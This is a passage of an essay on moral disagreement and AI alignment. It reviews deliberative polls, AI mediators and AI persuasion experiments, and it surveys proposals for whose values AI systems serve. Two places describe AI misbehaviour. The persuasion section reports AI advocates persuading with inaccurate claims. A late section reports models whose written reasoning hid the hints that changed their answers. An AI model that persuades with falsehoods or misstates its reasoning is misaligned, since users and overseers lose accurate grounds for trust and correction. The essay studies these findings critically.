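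Even the change in students' opinions may have been partly due to peer influence. At the end of each discussion, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged ranged from 5% to 79% across groups. In one group, a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others. Students' beliefs were also only loosely connected to their purchases. After the discussions, 20% of purchases by students who thought eating meat was unethical contained meat, compared with 26% of purchases by other students.

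The effect may not last, either. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study of economics students at another Californian college who learned about the effects of meat on the climate and health. Meat fell from about 58% of their purchases to about 54%, then gradually returned to its earlier level by year's end.

### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than they appear to. In the 2019 courses, the share of students who thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose by 17 percentage points, a large change for one class. But that increase also suggests that most students stayed on the side where they began, much like the people who read opposing reasons about a dilemma. Researchers who record only whether someone switches sides will miss smaller changes that a rating scale would detect.

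The participants also started from different positions. Stanley's participants had just made a choice when they read the case against it. The people who read about the surgeon had not yet said anything about the principle they later doubted. The researchers chose meat as their topic partly because they expected students' opinions about it to be unstable. Those students also had an article and most of an hour to think about one question.

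The partner in Ho's example is most like Stanley's participants because he has already taken a side, and he has far more at stake than they did. The woman's best chance is probably to start from something he believes, as Ho recommends, and give him time. None of these studies compared that approach with stating opposing reasons, so this is only a reasonable guess.

### Opponents who deliberate

In a deliberative poll, organisers ask a representative sample of citizens what they think, bring them together to discuss the issues with people who disagree, and ask them again. In September 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five issues, including immigration and health care. They read balanced briefing papers, talked in small groups with moderators and put questions to experts. The political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues reported in 2021 that Republicans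 and Democrats moved substantially closer on policy and disliked each other less, compared with a control group that did not take part.

This result is encouraging, but it is hard to say what caused it. Participants heard new facts, listened to opposing reasons and ate meals with people they would normally avoid, and any of these could have changed their minds. The organisers also deliberately mixed the groups, which matters because like-minded people often become more extreme when they talk among themselves, as Cass Sunstein has warned. So exchanging reasons can bring opponents closer in good conditions, but few families or legislatures can provide them.

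In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a political question. The system drafted several group statements and predicted how each member would rank them. The members then criticised the leading draft, and the system revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to move towards a shared view.

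This early result came from a much weaker language model than those available now. The human mediators were participants with no special training, and 56% is a narrow win over them. The members also never talked to each other, so the result doesn't show that they convinced each other. Some may have changed their views because they saw what the majority thought. A statement can also win support by being vague. Layla's parents could both sign a statement that her doctors should act in her interests and still disagree about the ventilator.

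### Persuasion and good reasons

More recent experiments have tested stronger models as advocates for one side. These experiments also matter for mediation, because a system that drafts a group's statement selects which arguments its members read. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a human or an AI that argued for it.

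Ordinary people raised agreement by 4.7 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and elite debaters raised it by 8.3 points. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research, and four of them were former world champions. AI raised agreement by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence.

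The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across both humans and AI, those who made more claims persuaded more.

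Someone who hears more evidence may have better grounds for changing her mind, but inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People also couldn't tell when they were being misled. They were about as likely to think a partner had lied or made things up when few of the partner's claims were inaccurate as when many were.

These people were persuaded by a false claim about what a policy would cost, so they were not responding only to good reasons. An equally fluent advocate could presumably have argued for the opposite policy, and at most one of the two conclusions would be correct. Success in persuading someone is therefore a poor test of whether the reasons are good, and so is failure, because Stanley's participants judged opposing reasons more harshly whatever those reasons were.

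Most of the change also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This doesn't show that the reasons were bad, because people forget good reasons too. The students in California who returned to eating meat may not have found a flaw in what they learned.

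For Ho, this means that a "compelling" reason can't simply be one that gets the other person to give way. If it were, the partner could meet his burden by having an AI send the woman dozens of claims that she has no time to check, and she could defeat any reason by refusing to give way. The experiment with the slower AI suggests that one defence is to limit how much each side may say at once. The woman could ask her partner for his three best reasons and a few days to check whether they are true.

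## Choosing whose values an AI system should serve

Suppose the woman in Ho's example asks an AI assistant whether it would be wrong to end her pregnancy, and then her partner asks it the same question. The company that built the assistant has already influenced both answers by choosing whether to train it to give a verdict, set out the arguments on each side, or decline to answer. That choice also applies to millions of other users, many of whom disagree about abortion.

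Researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI systems act on the right goals or values. A developer convinced of utilitarianism could train an AI assistant to recommend whatever produces the most well-being. Its Kantian users would then be taking advice based on a theory they reject, perhaps without knowing it.

### Fair principles instead of a true theory

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, made an influential case against building a single moral theory into AI systems. He doubts that any existing theory contains the whole truth about morality, but his argument doesn't depend on this doubt. Even a company that had found the true theory would have no reliable way to convince everyone else, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. If it built the theory into a powerful technology anyway,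 it would be imposing its values on people who disagree. Gabriel therefore leaves aside which theory is true and asks whether there is a fair way to choose principles for people who disagree.

Gabriel points out that people who spread their confidence over several ethical theories would still have to persuade others who had spread theirs differently.

A company that lets its system learn values from how people behave still has to choose whose behaviour to use, and people often do things they shouldn't. The training method may also favour one ethical theory over another. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can, which resembles a utilitarian trying to maximise happiness. Rights are harder to express in this form, because a right rules out certain actions however much good they would do.

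Gabriel considers human rights as a possible source of shared principles. Some people support them because they think life is sacred and others because they think rights promote welfare, so human rights could attract what Rawls called an overlapping consensus. But the rights with the widest support are mostly rights not to be harmed, which don't settle how an assistant should answer most questions. Rights to goods such as health care would offer more guidance, but fewer people accept them.

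Published codes of AI ethics have a similar weakness. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review of 84 documents, which found growing agreement on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differences over what these words meant and how to put them into practice. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa and South and Central America were underrepresented. Gabriel concludes that it may be too early to speak of a consensus.

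Gabriel's argument works well against a company that wants to build a contested moral theory into its AI system. But he starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, and he thinks developers may need to build in limits on oppressive practices even when most people in a society support those practices. Most readers will agree with him, but those who don't will see these limits as an imposition too. His approach therefore reduces how much a company imposes on its users but doesn't eliminate it.

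In a later paper with Geoffrey Keeling, *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel criticises two simpler targets for alignment, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither gives enough guidance when a system affects several parties. For example, an assistant that drafts an eviction letter helps the landlord and may harm the tenant, so telling it to be helpful and harmless doesn't settle whether it should write the letter. Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI with whatever principles emerge from fair processes.

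*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reaches a similar answer by considering who should choose the rules that balance the claims of users and society. It favours principles that come from fair public deliberation and people actively endorse, but offers only the hope that fairer and more participatory processes will develop.

### Negotiated norms in place of preferences

A traditional alternative is to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. In its usual form, the system gives each outcome *x* the score

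*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*)

where *U*₁(*x*) is how much the first person values the outcome, *w*₁ is the weight the system gives that person, and so on for all *n* people. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, on certain assumptions about rational choice, a system that respects every unanimous preference must score outcomes in this way.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think that maximizing the total satisfaction of people's preferences is the wrong target for AI. One of their examples is a system that could generate copyrighted stories, which most users say they would enjoy. If 90 readers would each gain 1 unit and ten authors would each lose 5, the total with equal weights is 90 − 50 = 40, so the system should produce the stories. If each author would instead lose 10 units, the total is 90 − 100 = −10,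 and it should not. Somebody has to decide how an author's loss compares with a reader's pleasure, and preferences alone don't settle that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto instead.

They also think that developers often misdescribe their own methods. When a company trains a model on human ratings, it typically asks the raters whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, not what they personally want, so the ratings are evidence about a standard. If most raters fail to notice some kind of discrimination, a system that follows the majority will miss it too, so it may be better to give more weight to the people affected.

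Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with norms that people negotiate for each role an AI system plays. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant should respect its user's values, admit when a choice is hard, leave that choice to the user and refuse to harm other people directly. People who could never agree on how to rank every possible outcome might still agree on many of these norms, just as Sunstein's judges can agree on a case without agreeing on a theory.

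If people don't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say each group can have its own AI system, provided it hardly affects anyone else. Where a system does affect others, the researchers hope people will negotiate at least minimal safety standards. Developers could also use norms that people *would* agree to under suitable conditions. This would require much less negotiation, but Teresa, the legislator who believes that life belongs to God, could fairly object that she never agreed to anything and that someone else decided which conditions were suitable.

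### Simulating a bargain

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose practical ways for an AI system to estimate what people would agree to. Ideally, they think, everyone affected by a decision would bargain with full information and unlimited time. Since that is rarely possible, they argue that a system should approximate the result with less demanding methods, such as following an existing rule, asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way, or simulating a negotiation between the parties.

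They suggest measuring how good an arrangement is by multiplying together each person's gain compared with no cooperation. Suppose Neil, who likes loud music, and Ruth, who likes to sleep, are considering two arrangements with hypothetical gains.

| Arrangement | Neil's gain | Ruth's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music until midnight, with Sundays quiet | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Music until ten, with headphones afterwards | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

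Adding the gains favours the first arrangement, but multiplying them favours the second, because the product is small whenever one person gains very little.

The gains depend on what would happen if Neil and Ruth didn't cooperate. If Neil could otherwise play music all night, Ruth would have to offer him something for each quiet hour, whereas if the building were otherwise silent, he would have to offer her something for each song. The formula doesn't determine which starting point is right, and that is much the same question as who should have the burden of giving reasons.

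Simulating a negotiation also takes time and computing power. Under this approach, a system should choose the method with the highest expected product after a deduction for the time and computing power it uses. A simple rule is enough for ordinary cases, but an unusual, high-stakes case may justify simulating a negotiation. For instance, a town may ban noise after 10 p.m., but if every neighbour has agreed to a New Year's Eve party, a system that takes the ban's purpose into account could allow an exception.

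Levine and colleagues tested four language models on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open an unreachable colleague's protected file without permission. In the 120 easy cases, breaking a common rule would benefit only the rule-breaker. In the 120 hard cases, it would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. The researchers prompted the models to answer directly, to apply rules, to simulate a bargain, or to decide first whether the case called for rules or a bargain.

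The models answered nearly all the easy cases correctly. On the hard cases, models that applied rules did badly, and models that simulated a bargain did almost perfectly but wrote the most text. Letting the model choose its method gave results in between, and seemed to help the smallest model most.

"Correct" here means the model gave the answer the researchers had derived from their own contractualist theory. The experiment therefore shows that prompts can make models reason in this way, not that the answers are morally right. The hard cases are also less contentious than the disputes Ho is concerned with, because everyone in them stands to gain. The couple may have no arrangement that leaves both better off, and simulating a bargain can't create one.

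A system that breaks a rule because it predicts that someone would consent can also be wrong about that person, who may learn of the breach only afterwards. This is a good reason to ask first whenever possible. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest modifying the approach to centre on impartial deliberation, which might at least make the result depend less on who has the stronger bargaining position.

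### Building in reasons

A developer could instead design a system to weigh moral reasons itself. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, sketches one based on language models. It would first learn from moral philosophy and from cases in which an otherwise acceptable principle leads to a terrible result, as when utilitarianism supports killing one patient to save five. This training would set a threshold that excludes indefensible arguments. The system would then learn how a particular community weighs the remaining considerations. One country might value merit over equality, for example, but no country could have the system discriminate against a religious minority.

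Faced with a moral problem, the system would work roughly as follows:

1. It draws up a "moral map" of the people involved and what is at stake for each.
2. It looks for a solution that satisfies every claim, a compromise between them, or a way to compensate whoever loses out. As it does so, it asks questions that add detail to the map.
3. If none of these works, it expands the map as far as it can, weighs all the admissible reasons, and chooses the option that they support most strongly overall.
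4. It considers what it still owes to the losing side, such as an apology.

For example, if one of two patients sharing a hospital room wants a breeze and the other is sensitive to cold, a robot nurse could put a quiet fan beside the first patient instead of opening the window. Full deliberation is slow, so Yaacov would also use its results to train a faster model for urgent decisions.

The search for creative solutions is the most attractive part of the design. People arguing about whether to open a window can easily overlook the option of using a fan. But the couple can't both get what they want, and the woman may have no way to compensate her partner for what he regards as the loss of a child. The system would then have to weigh their reasons, using weights it had learned from the community. Two women with identical pregnancies could get opposite advice because they live in different places,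 and a woman who disagrees with her neighbours would get advice based on their priorities rather than her own.

The threshold also favors some moral views over others. In earlier work, Yaacov argued that it must exclude refusing to sacrifice one person to save a million. Many people would agree, but a strict deontologist would find her position ruled out before the discussion began. Yaacov presents the whole design as a sketch for others to develop and leaves open what the system should do when the weights are close or disputed.

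Ruth Chang, whose account of options that are on a par came up in the discussion of the two liver patients, starts from that last difficulty. In her draft paper *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025), she argues that current AI design makes two mistakes about values. The first is to replace a value with something easier to measure. Amazon, for instance, wanted a program that would find the best job applicants, but the program looked for people who resembled the company's past hires. Most of those hires were men, so it marked down women's CVs. The second mistake is to ignore the possibility that options are on a par, so that a system treats hard choices as easy ones.

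Chang's "Parity Framework" would work from people's considered judgments about values, use different algorithms for different kinds of choice, and flag hard cases for humans to decide. Suppose a company's hiring system finds two candidates on a par. Arun is more productive, while Bing is more creative and works better in a team. The system reports this to the hiring committee. If the committee commits itself to productivity and picks Arun, the system from then on gives productivity just enough extra weight to rank Arun first. If the committee picks Arun without that commitment, the system keeps treating similar cases as hard. Chang thinks the commitment has to be real, so a machine that merely predicted it would end up with the wrong weights.

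This is a sensible way to keep people involved in the choices that most need them, and it suits a company that is entitled to decide what it wants from its staff. It is less suitable for an assistant that serves people with opposing values, for the same reason that a surgeon's commitment to Omar wouldn't satisfy Helen.

Both designs are meant to help someone decide what to do. In *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) instead built a system that only identifies the theory behind a decision. They collected 450 short descriptions of moral problems, 30 for each of 15 theories, including act utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and the ethics of care. A language model, DeepSeek V3, gave each case three scores, adding up to 1, for how well it fitted consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology. Their classifier combined these scores with the text and details such as the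 severity of the consequences. It picked the expected theory 88.9% of the time, compared with 77.8% when it had only the text and about 7% for guessing.

DeepSeek also generated some of the cases, so the classifier may partly have learned how one language model writes about ethics. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't resolve conflicts between theories. It could classify the woman's argument as mostly utilitarian and her partner's as mostly Kantian, which might help the couple understand each other, but they would still disagree.

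### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents describing how their models should behave. Neither company adopts an ethical theory. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to treat moral questions as open, divide its confidence among several views, and adjust principles and intuitions to fit each other, much as in reflective equilibrium. On contested political and social questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and not volunteer its own opinion. Businesses that use Claude can change many defaults and users can change some, but nobody can remove the few fixed prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make mass-casualty weapons.

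The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to describe the significant views on a contested question fairly. But if someone asks about a basic violation of human rights, such as slavery, the model should say clearly that it is wrong. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the businesses that build on its models, then the user's wishes.

An assistant that is balanced by default suits people who disagree and want to think for themselves, and the woman and her partner could probably both use one. But the companies still have to decide which questions count as contested. Teresa may feel that presenting assisted dying as an open question already concedes too much, just as an abolitionist in 1840 would have objected to a balanced summary of the arguments about slavery. Wide agreement is a practical test of whether a question is settled, although for much of history it would have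 given the wrong answer about slavery.

Written principles also leave a lot to interpretation. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points to evidence that in a substantial share of the comparisons used to train models, the stated principles conflict or don't favour either response. A person or a model must then judge how to read them. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model uses the constitution to criticise and revise its own responses, and Anthropic then trains it on the revisions. In OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, a model learns to reason about the written policy before it responds. In both cases, the model does much of the interpreting, so a user who reads the document knows only roughly what the assistant will do. Razeghi concludes that auditors need to examine the responses a model gives in actual use, because tests on other text can miss its failures.

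### Testing how models reason

Most tests of AI compare its answers with correct ones, which is hard to do for moral questions. MoReBench, a test that Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, assesses the reasoning instead. It contains 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria from experts on what reasoning about them should include or avoid. A model can, for example, get credit for identifying who would be hurt, weighing a trade-off, or giving advice that someone could act on, whichever defensible conclusion it reaches.

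Chiu and colleagues found that a model's size and its scores in mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well it did at moral reasoning. They also wrote 150 cases to test whether models could reason within five ethical theories, and the models handled some theories, including act utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, better than others. Newer models may do better overall, but if they still handle some theories better than others, an assistant that claims to present every side could make some sides sound more convincing, even though nobody chose to favor a theory.

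MoReBench suits Ho's project better than a test of verdicts would, because he also thinks people can judge reasons without first agreeing on the answer. But its criteria come from experts, who may share assumptions that many users don't. A model could also satisfy most of the criteria and still give a recommendation that half its users reject.

### Three cases for the default principle

Ho wrote about patients and families, not AI, and none of the alignment proposals discussed here uses his default principle. The following applications therefore extend his argument in ways he might not accept.

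**A request that affects only the user.** Nadia, an experienced walker, asks an assistant to plan a solo winter crossing of a mountain range. The assistant's developer thinks this is too dangerous. Since the developer objects to something Nadia wants to do, it seems to need a compelling reason to refuse. Pointing out the risk isn't one, because she already knows it.

But refusing to plan the trip doesn't stop Nadia from going. The default principle protects her from interference but gives her no right to anyone's help. The developer could even invoke the principle against her, since it wants to run its service without planning dangerous trips and she wants it not to refuse. She would then have to give the compelling reason.

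We need a further premise about the assistant's role to conclude that it should help. A librarian who refuses to fetch a book on mountaineering because he disapproves of the sport is failing to do his job, even though he isn't stopping anyone from climbing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues supply such a premise when they say that a good assistant respects its user's values. People who accept it can use the default principle to settle doubtful cases in Nadia's favour. The assistant may warn her about avalanches, but it should still plan the route.

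The difference between refusing to help and interfering will matter less if people come to depend on AI systems for ordinary tasks. If Nadia depends on a self-driving car, its refusal to take her to the start of the trail comes close to stopping her from going.

Marcus asks an assistant to find the new address of his former partner, Elena, who has moved without telling him. She presumably doesn't want him to find her, so by Ho's definitions she has to give a compelling reason. She could easily give one, since people who move without telling a former partner are sometimes in danger. But she can't give it to the assistant, because she doesn't know the conversation is happening.

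The assistant has to consider the reasons Elena would give if she were present, as it would in a simulated bargain. If it counted only the reasons people actually give, Marcus would wrongly win because she is absent. Here her reasons are strong enough to justify refusing. If Marcus instead asked for help writing an honest but harsh review of Elena's restaurant, the assistant should help. She would still object, but the prospect of losing customers is not a compelling reason against telling the truth.

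The doubtful cases are harder because a developer is choosing a policy for everyone who sends a similar message. Suppose one in a hundred people who ask for a former partner's address intends violence, and the assistant can't tell which. Nobody has a compelling reason to suspect Marcus in particular, yet a policy of helping all hundred would put one person in serious danger. A developer should therefore ask whether there is a compelling reason against the policy, and should require less certainty when the possible harm is grave, as clinicians do with some of their defaults. This weakens Ho's permissive bias considerably, but Ho meant it for cases where two people can both speak.

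A hospital is setting up an AI assistant to answer patients' questions, and two groups want it to use different default terms for the same practice. Joel's supporters want "assisted dying", because "suicide" sounds to them like a condemnation. Teresa's supporters want "assisted suicide", because they think the other phrase hides what happens. The assistant has to use some term, and an unfamiliar third one might only confuse patients.

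Both groups want something for themselves, and they can't both have it as the default. The disagreement is symmetric, like the one over the liver, and the default principle does not resolve it. Either group could say that the other is stopping it from using the assistant the way it prefers. The hospital could also claim to be the one wanting to act, and demand a compelling reason not to use whatever wording it likes. If that claim were accepted, the default principle would nearly always favour whoever owns the system, however many people had to use it.

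The groups can avoid part of the conflict by letting patients choose the wording. Each patient's choice affects hardly anyone else, so the hospital would need a good reason to forbid it. But most patients will probably never open the settings, and a leaflet that goes to everyone can't use each reader's preferred term.

The hospital needs a procedure for the disagreements that remain. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, argues that fairness requires respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength, and that randomness can play a part in this. If the hospital judged one group's claim to be one and a half times as strong as the other's, it could use that group's wording in a randomly chosen 60% of conversations and the other's in the remaining 40%. Neither group would lose completely. However, patients might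 find the changes in wording confusing, and the hospital would first have to judge how strong each claim is, which the groups also dispute.

### Who chooses the procedure

All of these proposals leave some choices to people the users didn't appoint. Under Levine and colleagues' proposal, someone must decide who takes part in a simulated bargain and what happens if it fails. Yaacov leaves open whether experts or ordinary people should supply the weights. A company that consults the public still writes the questions and can ignore the answers.

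A developer can't avoid choosing whose values a system serves, because a system with no deliberate defaults still behaves in some way. But the developer can make its choices easier to challenge, and Daniels and Sabin's four conditions for health care decisions suggest how. The published constitutions partly meet the first condition, publicity. Appeals are harder to arrange than in health care. A patient who dislikes a hospital's decision can usually find out whom to complain to, but someone who dislikes an assistant's answer may not know that a company chose it. Competition helps people who can switch to another assistant, but not those whose hospital or employer has picked one for them.

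### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The reasons an AI assistant gives for its answers may not be what produced them, so giving reasons may not make it easier to hold to account. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the figures may not hold for their successors. Yaacov accepts that it is an open question whether moral reasoning in words can reliably control what a system does. In his design, the fast model can't explain its decisions, and the slower system reconstructs the reasons afterwards, much as Haidt thinks people do.

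This matters less if a user only wants to know whether the reason is good. A reason can be good even if it isn't the real motive, as with the Chancellor's tax on sugary drinks. If an assistant tells Nadia that the snow is unstable in February, she can check this without knowing how the system arrived at it. But she needs to know what determines the system's answers if she wants to predict the next one, or suspects that its developer has biased it.

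Comparing similar cases can partly test whether an assistant's stated reason for a decision is the real one. Suppose an assistant refuses to write a satirical poem about a politician and says the poem would be disrespectful. A user can ask for the same poem about a politician from the opposing party. If the assistant writes that one, disrespect was not the whole reason for the refusal. Auditors could run thousands of such pairs, changing one detail at a time, to learn which details affect the answers, though they might miss a detail that nobody thought to change.

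### Values that no agreement should override

An agreement that is fair to its participants can still be terrible for other people. If a majority in some country wanted its AI systems to help persecute a minority, asking more people in that majority would not make the persecution acceptable. Gabriel, Yaacov, and Levine and colleagues all limit in some way what users or communities may have a system do, and Anthropic's prohibitions serve a similar purpose.

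Someone has to decide what goes on the list, and people who disagree about moral questions will disagree about that too. The partner might want it to include the protection of every human life from conception, and the woman might want it to include control over her own body. A company that accepted either would impose a disputed answer on everyone who uses its system, and neither the partner nor the woman could hope to change it by argument.

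Protecting what people need to challenge a decision later is easier to justify. They can't correct an unfair default if the system helps somebody silence them, falsify their votes or kill them. People with very different ethical theories have reason to want this protection, since any of them could be on the losing side next time. It wouldn't help those who can never speak for themselves, such as animals, and the partner would say it also leaves out the foetus.
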